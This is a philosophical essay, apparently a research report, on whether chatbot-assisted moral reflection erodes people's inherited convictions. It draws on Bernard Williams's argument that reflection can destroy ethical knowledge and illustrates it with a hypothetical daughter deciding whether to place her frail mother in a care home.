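# Whether AI-assisted moral reflection erodes users' locally held convictions

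## The question and the terms it needs

AI-assisted moral reflection is a conversation in which an AI system helps a person state, question or revise their values. The system is usually a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Some philosophers and psychologists worry that moral beliefs people learned by living in a family, a faith, a trade or a community might weaken under questioning, or that different people's beliefs might drift towards the same few positions. Either way, people might lose something they knew about how to live. Others think that many inherited beliefs need questioning.

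Suppose a woman's mother has become too frail to live alone. Her family raised her to believe that placing a frail parent in a care home is abandonment. She learned this by watching her mother nurse a grandmother at home and hearing how her aunts talked about a cousin who did otherwise, rather than through argument. By adulthood, she could tell immediately whether an arrangement amounted to looking after an old person or getting rid of one. Now a doctor recommends a home, and her job leaves her perhaps two free hours a day. She describes all this to a chatbot and asks for help thinking it through.

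The woman is invented, but many real carers share her belief. *The experiences of East Asian dementia caregivers in filial culture*, a systematic review, found that most carers saw placing a relative in a nursing home as a breach of filial piety (the Confucian duty to respect and care for one's parents), and that those who considered it faced criticism from their extended families. In *It's extremely hard but it's not a burden*, a study of families in Vietnam who look after relatives with dementia, one man said that caring for parents is "just the law of life".

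She has a practice-embedded conviction, which is a moral belief that its holder learned and applies by taking part in a way of life, and can use well without being able to justify it in general terms. The holder may still have some reasons for it, as the Vietnamese carers did. One expected her own children to do the same for her, and Buddhist ideas about merit also supported the duty. But their motto was "just do it", and it would be odd to suppose that they had first accepted a theory of reciprocity and then derived the nursing from it.

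*Negotiating filial care in transitions*, an ethnography of Chinese nursing homes, illustrates how much detail is involved in using the conviction well. The families there had already placed a parent, which the woman in the example would call abandonment, but they still thought in terms of filial duty. A Mr Wang visited his 84-year-old mother, who had severe dementia, three or four times a week. He stayed about an hour, walked her outside for the sunshine and filmed her daily life. He called most of their conversations pointless, since they repeated the same question about having eaten, but he kept coming. For these families, the adult children's presence was what counted, and it could not be delegated. So people can share a concept of filial care, disagree about whether placement violates it, and still have far more to guide them than a rule about care homes.

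### Thick and thin concepts

Abandonment, as the daughter uses the word, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness as an example. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the agent gave herself a certain priority over other people. Cruelty, courage and betrayal are also thick concepts. Thin concepts, such as right, wrong, good and permissible, evaluate without describing much.

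The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. On his account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains it, thick concepts are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". The facts decide whether the concept applies, and if it does apply, that usually gives someone a reason to act. Whether the daughter would be abandoning her mother depends on things she can find out, such as who would visit and whether her mother wants to go. If the answer is yes, she has a reason not to do it. "It would be wrong to place her" carries the same pressure and tells her almost nothing about what to look at. (The line is not a clean one. Moral realists, who think that there are objective moral facts, will say that the world settles what is wrong as well.)

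Thick concepts matter here because they seem better candidates for moral knowledge than thin ones. It is hard to say how anyone knows that lying is sometimes wrong, but easier to believe that a person can tell that a particular act was cowardly. The philosopher Mark Platts thought that people do this "by looking and seeing". Williams also found knowledge more plausible for thick concepts than for thin ones, though for different reasons, and he argued that reflection could destroy it. Non-cognitivists hold that moral language mainly expresses attitudes such as approval rather than stating facts, so they will be suspicious of any talk of moral knowledge. Anyone who worries that chatbots destroy moral knowledge is assuming, against the non-cognitivists, that such knowledge exists.

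### Who has these conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people were asking what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. The rest were about ethics, parenting, spirituality, law or personal development. This breakdown probably undercounts moral reflection, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and the daughter's could easily have gone under health or relationships.

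Her question is also closer to what people ask AI in practice than the trolley problems used in moral psychology. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that people are much more likely to ask an LLM about obligations to family than about whether to sacrifice one stranger to save several. Many users in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described taking moral dilemmas and spiritual questions to a chatbot, although some doubted that an AI should have any part in shaping moral or religious belief.

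*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) proposes a candidate mechanism by which people with a strong inherited morality might come to consult AI on moral questions, though one might expect them to avoid it. Religious life makes a habit of seeking moral guidance from clergy, scripture and self-reflection, and a believer who already consults several sources may find it natural to add another.

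Most of these conversations take place on general-purpose chatbots, but some researchers build systems specifically for moral reflection. CONSIDER, the prototype in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), takes a user through a structured disagreement and then passes the transcript to separate LLMs for analysis. The user gets an account of where the two sides agreed, where they disagreed, and where they might have agreed on matters that never came up. The analysis also covers the user's "epistemic humility" (how far they admitted uncertainty and engaged with counterarguments) and how strongly moral dimensions such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured.

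### Four things that erosion can mean

Suppose someone claims that the daughter's conversation eroded her conviction. At least four different things could have happened, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

In the simplest case, she gives the conviction up. Before the conversation she thinks that placing her mother would be wrong, and afterwards she does not. To detect this, a researcher needs ratings from before and after the conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. It helps to have a comparison group who talked to a chatbot about something else, since people's answers vary a little when they rate the same thing twice. A later follow-up also helps, because it can show whether she has given the conviction up or only wavered for a few days.

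She might also keep the conviction but hold it less firmly. A rating of how wrong the act is can miss this completely, because she might answer 8 both times, first with no doubt and later with a good deal. A move from 8 to 6 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that she now thinks placement less bad, or that she thinks it just as bad but is less sure. The researcher therefore has to ask about confidence separately. In this report, "unsettling" means either losing confidence in a conviction or abandoning it after reflection, and it does not imply harm. CONSIDER's analysis of epistemic humility looks for acknowledged uncertainty as something worth encouraging, so the designers of such a system may see a drop in confidence as a sign that it worked, even if another observer calls it erosion.

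The conviction may also come out in different words without either number changing. The daughter went in saying "I would be abandoning her". She comes out saying that she has a strong duty to protect her mother's wellbeing, subject to her own needs. She may be just as certain that the care home is wrong, but the new sentence leaves out somebody sitting there for an hour to answer the question about having eaten. To detect this, a researcher has to compare how she describes her situation before and after. A better test would also give her new cases (a parent who asks to go, a son who pays for the best home in the city and never visits) and check whether she still sorts them as she used to. CONSIDER shows how easily this change could happen, since a summary organised by autonomy, harm and fairness offers the user those headings in place of her own.

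Philosophers have long disputed whether a restatement must lose detail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute with the word "chaste". John McDowell argued that someone wholly outside the sexual morality behind the word could not predict how insiders would apply it to new cases. On this view, the cases share only the word's evaluative point, so no neutral description will pick out the same ones, even with "and that is wrong" added. R. M. Hare replied that an outsider could notice similarities among the old cases and extrapolate. McDowell's view implies that any translation of "abandonment" into neutral terms will get some cases wrong. Hare's view allows a faithful translation, but it would probably be long, and a chatbot's one-line summary of the daughter's values is unlikely to provide it.

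Convergence, the fourth outcome, is a fall in the differences between people's convictions, so studying the daughter alone cannot reveal it. Suppose she rates placement 9 for wrongness and a man with a quite different upbringing rates it 1. After talking to the same chatbot, she rates it 6 and he rates it 4. The average is still 5, so a study that reports only average change would find nothing, even though the gap between the two has shrunk from 8 points to 2. The average can also change without convergence. If ratings of 9 and 5 become 7 and 3, both people have moved but are as far apart as before. The evidence therefore has to be a measure of spread across people, such as the standard deviation, from before and after. Differences in wording also need to be compared across people before and after, because people could go on disagreeing about care homes while coming to argue about them in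 the same vocabulary, and ratings would not show this.

### Changed attitudes and lost knowledge

None of these outcomes is by itself a loss of moral knowledge, because nobody can know something false. If the daughter's conviction was false, she loses a belief but not knowledge when she drops it.

This could happen in her case, because convictions about care homes often depend on beliefs about what care homes are like. *Motivations for being informal carers of people living with dementia*, a systematic review, includes a 2011 study by Chang and colleagues in which carers saw placement as a violation of filial piety. The same carers distrusted the quality of nursing homes and thought of them as places where people go to die. Suppose the daughter assumes something similar, but the home down the road is well staffed and full of visitors. The chatbot suggests that she go and look, she does, and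 she changes her mind, so her rating falls from 9 to 3. It would have fallen just as far if the chatbot had talked her out of something true with a bad argument, and a more precise rating or a larger sample would not help tell the two cases apart.

Sometimes the concept itself is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a class of "objectionable" thick concepts, whose built-in values people ought to reject. Many people put "chaste" and "lewd" in this class. Someone who stops judging others by their chastity has changed, but those who find the concept objectionable will not agree that she has lost knowledge. Is filial abandonment, stretched to cover every care home, a concept of this kind? In *‘It Should Be All Hands on Deck’*, a study of disability care in China, older people and family carers described filial piety as both a moral pillar and a source of stress. Deciding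 whether the duty is real takes a moral argument, because neither the stress nor a survey of attitudes can settle it.

Knowledge requires justification as well as truth, since a person can be right by luck. Losing that justification is therefore another way to lose knowledge. A defeater is information or an argument that removes a person's justification for a belief, whether or not the belief is true. If the chatbot gives the daughter an objection she cannot answer, she may lose her justification, and with it her knowledge, even though her conviction is true and she still holds it. Restatement could have a similar effect if she still endorses the sentence "placing her would be wrong" but can no longer tell which arrangements amount to abandonment. A change in her rated attitude is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of knowledge.

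### Why people disagree about it

Part of the dispute is over what a moral assistant is for. *AI as IA* (2025), a study of AI as a means of human enhancement, describes a proposal by Giubilini and Savulescu for an adviser that works out what the user's own stated values imply, and another by Lara and Deckers for a Socratic interlocutor that spurs the user to think harder. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would take the daughter's conviction as given and help her live up to it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to erode her convictions. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises the natural objection that the user's principles might be inadmissible. It argues that moral improvement involves much more than learning the right thing to do, and that an assistant achieves it only by exposing people to correct and convincing moral reasoning. On that view, users presumably ought to give up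 some inherited convictions, and an assistant that left them all intact would be doing its job badly.

The other camp argues that AI could cause moral deskilling. In its view, people learn moral perception and practical wisdom by exercising them, so a technology that does this for them will leave them worse at both. This concern applies directly to practice-embedded convictions, which people acquire only through practice. So far, the claim rests mostly on argument. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on the subject.

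Landes and colleagues think the effect on a user's moral understanding depends greatly on how she comes to change her mind. If the daughter weighs the chatbot's reasons and finds them good, the conversation can add to her understanding. If she adopts a view because the chatbot gave it, which is moral deference, the conversation can halt or even reverse that growth, though her new opinion might be the same in both cases.

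AI developers have taken a position too, at least on paper. Anthropic asks Claude in its guidance to respect users' right to reach their own conclusions and to foster independent thinking. It reasons that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same. One result the company wants to avoid is "a homogenization of views".

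## How reflection could destroy moral knowledge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams reached what he called the "notably un-Socratic conclusion" that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge". People who recommend examining one's values usually assume that doing so will leave a person knowing at least as much as before. Socrates held a stronger view. He thought that nothing unreflective could count as knowledge, so reflection had no knowledge to destroy.

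He reaches this conclusion from three premises. People who do not reflect on their ethical concepts can still have knowledge when they use them. Reflection tends to dislodge those concepts. The more general discussion that follows does not, at least as things stand, give people new ethical knowledge. If these premises are right, people who reflect can end up with less ethical knowledge than they started with.

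### The hypertraditional society

To find out whether unreflective people can have ethical knowledge, Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever wonder whether they should. He admits that it is artificial, since many real traditional societies contain people who question and criticise. He also regards as a myth the idea that the West had a whole and harmonious community life until the Reformation or the Industrial Revolution shattered it.

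In a village of this kind, where everyone uses "abandonment" much as the daughter's family did, a villager might say that a certain son has abandoned his mother. She knows this only if her belief is true and it is no accident that she is right. Williams explains the second condition with a die. Someone who looks at the die and sees a six knows that it came up six, because if it had come up four, she would have seen a four. Williams says that her belief "tracks the truth", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick.

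The villager's belief can track the truth too, if judgments like hers can be true at all. She would take back her accusation if she learned that the son went to the coast because his mother begged him to earn money for her medicine, and that he sends it every month.

One reason for doubt is that an outsider cannot repeat them. An anthropologist in the village might learn to predict exactly when people will call someone F, where F is one of their thick concepts. If it is true that the boy is F, the anthropologist should apparently be able to say so himself, but he will not, because F is not a concept of his. Williams replies with an example from school slang. Suppose that pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and that by general agreement only members of the school may use the name. An outsider cannot properly say "Robertson is at Weeds". He can, however, report that Smith said it and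 add that what Smith said is true. People can therefore recognise a truth that they are in no position to assert. (The cases differ in one respect, as Williams admits. The outsider has another way to refer to the building, whereas the anthropologist has no term of his own that picks out the same things as F.)

A second doubt is that the villagers' way of talking might rest on a mistake, as talk of magic does. A villager who says that a curse killed the cow may have followed every local rule for identifying curses, but she is still wrong, because magic is supposed to cause things and the cow died of something else. Perhaps "he abandoned her" is mistaken in a similar way. If it implies that nobody anywhere may treat a parent like that, an outsider may think the implication false and reject the judgment too.

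Whether it does imply this depends on what we think the villagers are doing. On the "objectivist" model, they are trying, in their local way, to find out the truth about values, and their judgments have general implications they have never considered, just as a remark about the stars does. On the "nonobjectivist" model, their judgments are part of their way of life and don't already contain answers to general questions nobody has raised. Williams concludes that the villagers have ethical knowledge on the nonobjectivist model but almost certainly lack it on the objectivist one, because some of those general implications would probably prove false if examined. This result is slightly perverse, because the people most committed to objective ethical truth may have to deny that the villagers have any ethical knowledge.

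The villager's knowledge is also quite limited. She knows that this son abandoned his mother, but not that "abandonment" is a better concept to live by than whatever people use in the next valley, because she has never thought about it.

### From thick questions to thin ones

Suppose someone comes home to their village after years abroad and describes how other people live. The villagers begin to wonder about their own arrangements. Williams phrases their question as "Is this a good way of living compared with others?"

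Some beliefs survive this kind of scrutiny easily. People who learn how light and the eye produce colour experience don't stop calling grass green. The explanation shows why colour vision is a reliable guide to the physical world, so it also justifies their colour judgments. An anthropologist could likewise explain how the concept of abandonment helps the villagers find their way around their social world. But other concepts do the same for people in other social worlds. The villagers want to know whether their own social world is a good one, and explaining how they came to have the concept will not settle that.

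People who want to assess every ethical outlook at once need ethical considerations to do so, but they cannot rely on the vocabulary of any one outlook. A villager who says that foreigners live badly because they abandon their parents, for example, is using the concept in dispute. Williams thinks this pushes the discussion towards thin concepts, such as what is right or what anyone ought to do. The facts do not guide the use of these concepts as they guide the use of "abandonment", so on his view beliefs that use them have nothing to track. He can imagine scientists converging on an answer because it is true, but he sees no hope of explaining agreement on general ethical principles in the same way.

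He allowed some exceptions. A few vague beliefs, such as that one needs a special reason to kill someone, would survive reflection. People would also know one general truth if a study of human nature showed that one kind of life was best for human beings, though he doubted that it would show this.

Williams thought that moral philosophers were making things worse. He believed that modern people have too few ethical ideas and should hold on to as many as they can. He complained that ethical theorists tend to assume people have too many, some of which may be mere prejudices.

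The shift to thin concepts is probably the weakest step in the argument. T. M. Scanlon, following Samuel Scheffler's review of the book, points out that ethical theorists also work with concepts such as well-being, consent and rights to privacy, which have plenty of empirical content. Thick and thin concepts then differ in this respect only by degree. If the daughter stops asking whether she is abandoning her mother and asks whether her mother consents to the move, she can still get the answer right or wrong. She has exchanged one concept with factual content for another, and it is not obvious that she knows less, though she may know different things. Williams himself expected some thick concepts to survive reflection and thought that an ethical life that relied on them would be more stable. His argument therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that reflection *can* destroy knowledge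 than to any claim that it usually does.

The word "reflection" also needs a clearer definition. *Bernard Williams and the Nature of Moral Reflection* (1989) notes that Williams describes his imaginary society in one place as minimally given to general reflection and in another as having none, and takes this as a sign that the notion is too vague for the argument that relies on it. Some kinds of thinking must be harmless. When the villager finds out whether the son sends money, she is thinking about whether her concept applies, and nobody supposes that this threatens her knowledge in the way that asking whether to use the concept at all does.

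### Giving up a concept

Williams's example of a concept that people have lost is chastity. In a later reply to critics, he said that over the past two centuries or less modern societies have given it up, lost hold of it or drifted away from it. The philosopher A. W. Moore quotes this remark in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003) and explains how such a loss might happen. On his account, a thick concept has a point only for people who hold certain other beliefs. As they come to understand human nature or history better, they may discover that some of those beliefs are false. They then see that the concept does not do what they thought it did, and they no longer want to think in those terms, even though the concept itself is neither true nor false.

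Suppose people in some society care about chastity partly because they believe a woman's past lovers affect the character of her later children. Biologists refute this, and one reason for caring disappears. Over a few generations, the other reasons disappear too. A woman who could tell at once whether a courtship was chaste leaves a diary, and her great-granddaughter understands every judgment in it but never makes such judgments herself.

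Williams uses "destroyed" to mean that the great-grandmother's descendants have lost the ability to form beliefs of that kind, and so can no longer have that kind of knowledge. He does not mean that her judgments have become false, or that anyone has discovered she never knew what she thought she knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) makes the same point about brutality. In a society that is clear about when the word applies, there are facts about brutality and people can know them, but if the society loses the concept and the social setting that goes with it, it loses the knowledge too. Alan Thomas (2024), in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, suggests treating this as a failed presupposition. People can make a judgment only if they have access to the concepts in it, and social change can take that access away.

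This happens to groups, usually slowly, and Moore calls it a social phenomenon. If the daughter persuades herself to stop using a word that her aunts still use, that is not yet the kind of loss Williams had in mind, although such losses might start that way.

Williams did not advocate a return to unreflective tradition, which he thought was impossible. A person can set out to reflect less, but she can't succeed while keeping that aim in mind. In a whole society, some people will refuse to forget the questions and will remind everyone else. Williams called the results of trying to restore past ways of life often "ludicrous on a small scale and hideous on a larger one". He said that suppressing reflection to protect traditional knowledge would be like a woman trying to regain her old life by killing the children who disrupted it. He also denied that having ethical knowledge is necessarily the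 best ethical state to be in. People who lose it through reflection may learn a good deal about history and human nature and come to understand their ethical lives better.

### Confidence instead of certainty

Traditionalists fear that reflective people will end up with no convictions at all if they cannot have much ethical knowledge at a general level. Williams takes this fear seriously, but he thinks traditionalists share a mistake with liberals who are proud of their indecision. Both assume that an ethical conviction has to be a kind of certainty. Believing that certainty is possible does not help people who cannot agree on what to be certain about.

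Some philosophers have said instead that a conviction is a decision to live by certain principles. Williams finds this even less plausible, because being convinced is partly passive, in that the conviction has to come to a person. People could not think of a conviction as something they had simply chosen unless the choice had seemed inescapable, and then the inescapability would need explaining. In any case, someone who is uncertain about ethics will be just as uncertain about what to decide.

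He suggests that ethical life needs confidence, which he regards as basically a social phenomenon. Upbringing, institutions and public discussion help to foster it, and how they do so is a question for psychology and the social sciences. A person can have confidence when her society lacks it, but she will hold her attitudes differently, if only because she becomes conscious of them. The daughter's aunts may have looked after people without thinking of themselves as having views about care homes, but if the daughter works in a city where most of her colleagues have a parent in a home, she knows that she has such views.

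Confidence in this sense is compatible with argument. Williams says that a society that tries to create it by suppressing argument will probably fail, and will lose other good things in the attempt. He adds that confidence is one good among others and that people should not give up too much for it. But reflection also takes time and occupies "psychological space", and how much of it people should do depends on what they count as a life worth living. So a loss of certainty is not, by itself, the loss he describes. The daughter could admit that she might be wrong about care homes and still use the concept of abandonment with confidence.

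### Moore's statement of the claim

Moore states Williams's claim more exactly in order to defend part of it. In Moore's version, people reflect on true judgments of a certain kind and find that they can no longer make judgments of that kind, even though they once made those very judgments and can see that they were connected to what made them true in the way knowledge requires.

The last condition is the strange one, and an ordinary change of mind doesn't meet it. A villager who decides that her people were wrong about emigrant sons no longer thinks her old belief about them was knowledge. Someone who has forgotten her school chemistry can see that she once knew it, but reflection didn't cause her to forget it, and she can learn it again.

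There are also harmless ways for reflection to destroy knowledge, and Moore goes through three of them:

- A juggler thinks about what his hands are doing and no longer knows how to go on. His knowledge is practical, and nothing in principle stops a juggler from thinking and juggling at once.
- A flustered exam candidate is about to write "Early Gothic", wonders why, and no longer knows that this is the right answer. She has lost knowledge of a fact, but a calmer candidate would have kept it.
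- A man knows how to avoid facing an unpleasant truth about himself, until he reflects that he is doing exactly that. This knowledge could not survive the reflection, but it is again a kind of know-how.

In Williams's case, people know facts, but something about that knowledge itself makes it vulnerable to reflection. Moore explains that reflection does not always destroy such knowledge, but if it does, people cannot regain it while they keep reflecting.

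Williams contrasted moral reflection with the way cyclists and tightrope walkers can falter when they think about their movements. A tightrope walker who thinks about his feet may wobble, but that gives him no reason to conclude that he should be doing something else, whereas people who reflect on chastity and abandon it conclude that they should think about sex in other terms.

Even so, (a) to (d) may seem impossible to satisfy together, because people who can see that a judgment was knowledge should be able to make it again. The school slang example doesn't quite answer this objection, because the outsider can say where Robertson is in different words. Moore offers an analogy with tense. In 1960, people knew that no one had ever walked on the moon. People today can see that this was true and that those who believed it had good evidence. But nobody can now know that no one has ever walked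 on the moon, because the point in time from which people made that judgment has passed. Williams thinks that an ethical point of view can be lost in the same way.

The analogy is imperfect in a few ways, as Moore recognises. People today can still judge that no one has ever walked on the moon, although they would be wrong. People who have lost the concept of chastity can't even make a false judgment with it, unless they are playing a part. More seriously, people today can say "Before 1969, no one had ever walked on the moon". If this expresses what people knew in 1960, the knowledge has survived and only the wording has changed. Moore replies that it doesn't quite do so, because people in 1960 were not referring to 1969. Some philosophers hold that what people knew then was tensed, so no later sentence could express it. Moore concedes that the issue is partly terminological, since it depends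 on how one counts the things people know. Another difference is that people might be able to return to a concept they have lost, but nobody can go back to 1960.

I think the analogy answers the charge of incoherence. It shows that knowledge can depend on a point of view, and that people who have left that point of view can still recognise the knowledge as knowledge. It doesn't settle whether ethical outlooks are points of view of this sort.

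### Whether only the attitude disappears

If R. M. Hare's account of thick concepts were right, Williams's claim would be much less interesting. On such accounts, "coward" has a factual part, which says that someone has a certain attitude to danger, and an evaluative part, which expresses the speaker's disapproval. Reflection might remove the disapproval without removing any factual knowledge. People who stopped talking about abandonment would still know who visits whom and how often, but would no longer mind. Moore agrees that if thick concepts could be divided in this way, "reflection can destroy knowledge" would be a needlessly paradoxical description of something innocuous.

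Williams replies that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept are not separable. Like McDowell on "chaste", he thinks there may be no neutral description that fits the same cases as the concept. He does not claim to have proved this of every thick concept, and says his argument hardly needs more than the possibility that it is true of some.

But even if he is right, it's not clear how much people lose. He insists that an insightful outsider can learn to anticipate how the villagers will use their concept by imagining his way into their concerns. A woman who has left the outlook behind could presumably do it better still. She can tell, for any family, whether her aunts would say someone had been abandoned. She can still draw all of their distinctions, but without endorsing the concept. She no longer thinks, in her own voice, that a man has abandoned his mother, and she has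 lost the reason for action that came with that thought.

On Williams's view, she now has knowledge about her aunts' judgments and has lost some knowledge about the man. That difference is real but smaller than "destroyed" suggests, and it would probably grow with time. Her children, who never used the word, would have to learn it as an anthropologist does, and might never do so.

### Whether knowledge must survive inspection

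Moore finds the materials for a powerful objection in Williams's own book on Descartes, published in 1978. There Williams says that if knowledge is what it claims to be, it is knowledge of what is there anyway. Suppose that the daughter's aunt knows that a cousin abandoned his father. A woman from another culture knows something about the same arrangement, using a thick concept of her own, and nobody could combine the two judgments into a single view. The objection then runs as follows:

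1. If both women have knowledge, they have it about the same world, so there must be some coherent account of why their judgments differ and how both can be knowledge.
2. The account cannot replace their thick concepts with factual counterparts, because Williams denies that there are any.
3. It must therefore fully acknowledge what each of them knows.
4. Either woman could give this account, but to do so she would have to stand back from her own judgment, which is to reflect on it.
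5. So her knowledge has to be able to survive the reflection that shows it to be knowledge.

Williams could reply that ethical knowledge is not what it seems, as he does say that ethical thought "has no chance of being everything it seems". Moore thinks this reply would do too much damage to Williams's own position. Either it would weaken the claim that the villagers have knowledge, or it would weaken the argument in the Descartes book, because people could then ask whether their knowledge of colours is what it seems.

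Moore prefers to question the move from step 3 to step 5. To acknowledge what someone knows, one has to see that her judgment is knowledge, but one does not have to make that judgment oneself. A historian can learn enough about the aunt's culture, and about the cousin, to see that the aunt's judgment is true and well founded, without ever calling anyone's conduct "abandonment" herself. Moore compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Cats have four legs" uses the word "cats", while "'Cats' has four letters" only mentions it. Similarly, the historian only needs to mention the aunt's concept to acknowledge what the aunt knows.

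Thomas gives the example of Oscar Wilde, who remarked that "blasphemy" was not a word of his. A historian could hold that Wilde and the conservatives he scandalised both had knowledge. Her account could entail that what each of them knew was true, even though nobody could live by both outlooks at once.

Moore had argued against Williams in 1991. He later decided that he had been wrong to assume that one must endorse a judgment to explain how it amounts to knowledge, since an indirect endorsement is enough. In *More on Williams on Ethical Knowledge and Reflection* (2024), he again argues that Williams's claim is coherent. His defence relies on the idea that people have ethical knowledge from a particular ethical standpoint.

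I find this reply convincing, but it works only if the historian is willing to call the aunt's judgment true. Someone who thinks that "he abandoned his father" implies "he acted wrongly", and who sees nothing wrong with what the cousin did, will say that the aunt was mistaken and so had no knowledge to lose. The defence therefore still depends on the nonobjectivist view of what the aunt was doing when she judged the cousin.

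### Taking the concept up again

Williams's doctrine also holds that if people do lose knowledge when they give up a concept, they can't readopt the concept and get the knowledge back. Moore says he is much more sceptical about this part of the doctrine, and he offers only a limited defence of it.

He begins with Euclidean geometry. For centuries people thought that it described physical space, then found out that it does not. Even if they had eventually stopped using its concepts altogether, anyone could have revived them for purely theoretical purposes, and it would still have been true that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to two right angles. Thick concepts are different because nobody can use them in a purely theoretical way. Anyone who calls someone a coward in earnest takes on practical commitments, and doing so requires confidence in the concept.

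People may not be able to regain that confidence. Moore imagines a community that uses a thick concept to distinguish between people, believing that the distinction matches a genetic difference. They discover that no such difference exists and drop the concept. As long as they remember why they dropped it, the old distinction will look completely unprincipled to them, and it is hard to see how they could start drawing it again.

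Moore also compares the loss to Cartesian doubt. A man who knows that there is a table in front of him starts to wonder whether he can rule out that he is dreaming, and ends up with only a shaken belief. Perhaps he is psychologically unable to recover his confidence while he goes on wondering. Or perhaps his reflection has created a demand for justification that he cannot meet, so that no reflective state he could reach would count as confidence. Moore thinks the second explanation would not be absurd for either the table or ethics, but this doesn't show that it is true.

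The genetic example is persuasive because the community learned something true that removed the point of the concept. But people also drop a concept because it has become embarrassing or because a misleading argument has put them off it, and nothing obvious would stop them from taking it up again later. If a clever colleague argues the daughter out of her conviction, she might see the flaw in the argument a month later and return to her conviction, having been without the knowledge for a month at most.

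### Concepts that every society might share

Many philosophers reject Williams's account more thoroughly. Moore lists Simon Blackburn, John McDowell, Hilary Putnam and J. E. J. Altham among them. McDowell is one of the main sources of the argument that thick concepts cannot be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts, so a philosopher can evidently accept that argument and still reject Williams's conclusion.

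Warren Quinn, in *Reflection and the loss of moral knowledge* (reprinted in 1993), takes Williams to be saying that philosophy destroys the only real moral knowledge people can have, and that ethics is objective only when it is philosophically naive. This goes a bit beyond what Williams says, which is that reflection *can* destroy knowledge. By reflection he means a habit of questioning that has spread through modern societies, of which philosophy is a small part. But Quinn's version shows how odd it would be if only people who never asked whether they had moral knowledge could have it.

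The most direct way to resist Williams's argument is to deny that societies differ as deeply as he says. David Wiggins discussed a case in which some boys set fire to a cat, and claimed that there is "nothing else to think" but that what they did was cruel. Williams agreed that this is so for anyone who uses the concept of cruelty, but said that nothing in the situation can bring someone to use the concept if they don't already. This would not matter very much if every society had a core of shared thick concepts, including cruelty. People could then compare their way of life with others and still have shared concepts to argue with, and they might keep the concept of cruelty even if reflection led them to give up that of chastity.

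Thomas reports that Williams considered two versions of this idea. The first is that there is a single correct list of virtues and that the evidence against it can be dismissed. Williams was amused to meet a researcher in Los Angeles who was adapting Aquinas's list to modern conditions, and he doubted that a list from a thirteenth-century friar needed only adjustment. The second is that societies vary because they express the same underlying concepts differently, and that an account of moral error can explain the remaining disagreements. Williams thought such a theory might be possible but said that nobody had produced one and that pretending otherwise was "simply bluff".

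Thomas, who worked with Williams and defends moral knowledge against him, judges Williams's argument "not proven". He accepts that defenders of moral knowledge owe more of an explanation than they have given. But he suspects that the story of the hypertraditional society brings in an unrealistic picture of justification, in which people try to vindicate their entire ethical outlook from completely outside it. Social change is mostly piecemeal, and I would add that most moral reflection is too. When the daughter wonders whether "abandonment" really covers every care home, she can still use her other thick concepts to ask whether moving her mother would be cruel or ungrateful, and whether keeping her in an empty flat all day would be the greater neglect.

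## What an AI does when it questions a person's values

A chatbot would probably lead the daughter through this kind of piecemeal reflection, basing each question on her previous answer. Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to work in a similar way, by checking that it and the user agreed about what had happened, adding new perspectives and information, and ending each round with a key question. Some researchers instead tell a chatbot to push a particular view. But even a chatbot that pushes no view has to choose its questions, and some questions challenge a practice-embedded conviction much more than others.

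### Five moves

Suppose the daughter has told the chatbot that putting her mother in a home would be abandoning her. The chatbot asks her to define abandonment. She has never had to do this, so she tries "leaving her with strangers". The chatbot points out that she left her mother with strangers for nine days last winter, when her mother was in hospital with pneumonia, so the definition is wrong. This doesn't show that she never knew what abandonment was, because she could see straight away that the hospital stay didn't count. Most people can recognise a chair without being able to define one. The danger is that she keeps the definition and trusts it over what she can recognise. She might decide, for example, that everyone leaves their parents with strangers sometimes, so abandonment can't be very serious.

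Next the chatbot asks why it would be wrong to move her mother into a home. She says that her mother would be unhappy there. This is useful because she can visit the home and find out whether it is likely. But it was the first reason that came to mind, and now the whole conviction seems to depend on it. If the chatbot replies that many residents settle in after a few months, she may feel that she has lost the argument, even though her aunts never thought that happiness was all that mattered. If it keeps asking why, she will end up saying something like "because she's my mother" and have nothing to add. The chatbot could treat this as a claim that still needs support, or accept that reasons have to stop somewhere. Someone who says that suffering is bad can't say much more either, and few people would ask for a further reason.

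The chatbot could also try a counterexample, such as a man who keeps his mother at home but leaves her in front of the television from eight in the morning until seven at night and eats his dinner in another room. The chatbot asks whether he has abandoned her, and the daughter says yes at once. Her answer implies that a person can abandon a parent who still lives at home, and she may start to wonder whether someone could move a parent into a care home without abandoning her. Her belief about care homes might then weaken even as her understanding of abandonment improves. Of the five moves, this one seems the most likely to leave the conviction better understood, because she answers by applying the concept of abandonment. A counterexample works badly when it has too little detail. If the chatbot asks whether it is abandonment to place "a parent with dementia" in a care home, she may hesitate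 only because she wants to know more about the family.

Then comes a check for consistency. The daughter has mentioned that her friend Linh placed her father last year and did nothing wrong. The chatbot points out that she seems to believe three things:

1. Anyone who places a parent they could have looked after at home abandons that parent.
2. Linh placed her father, and she could have looked after him at home.
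3. Linh did not abandon her father.

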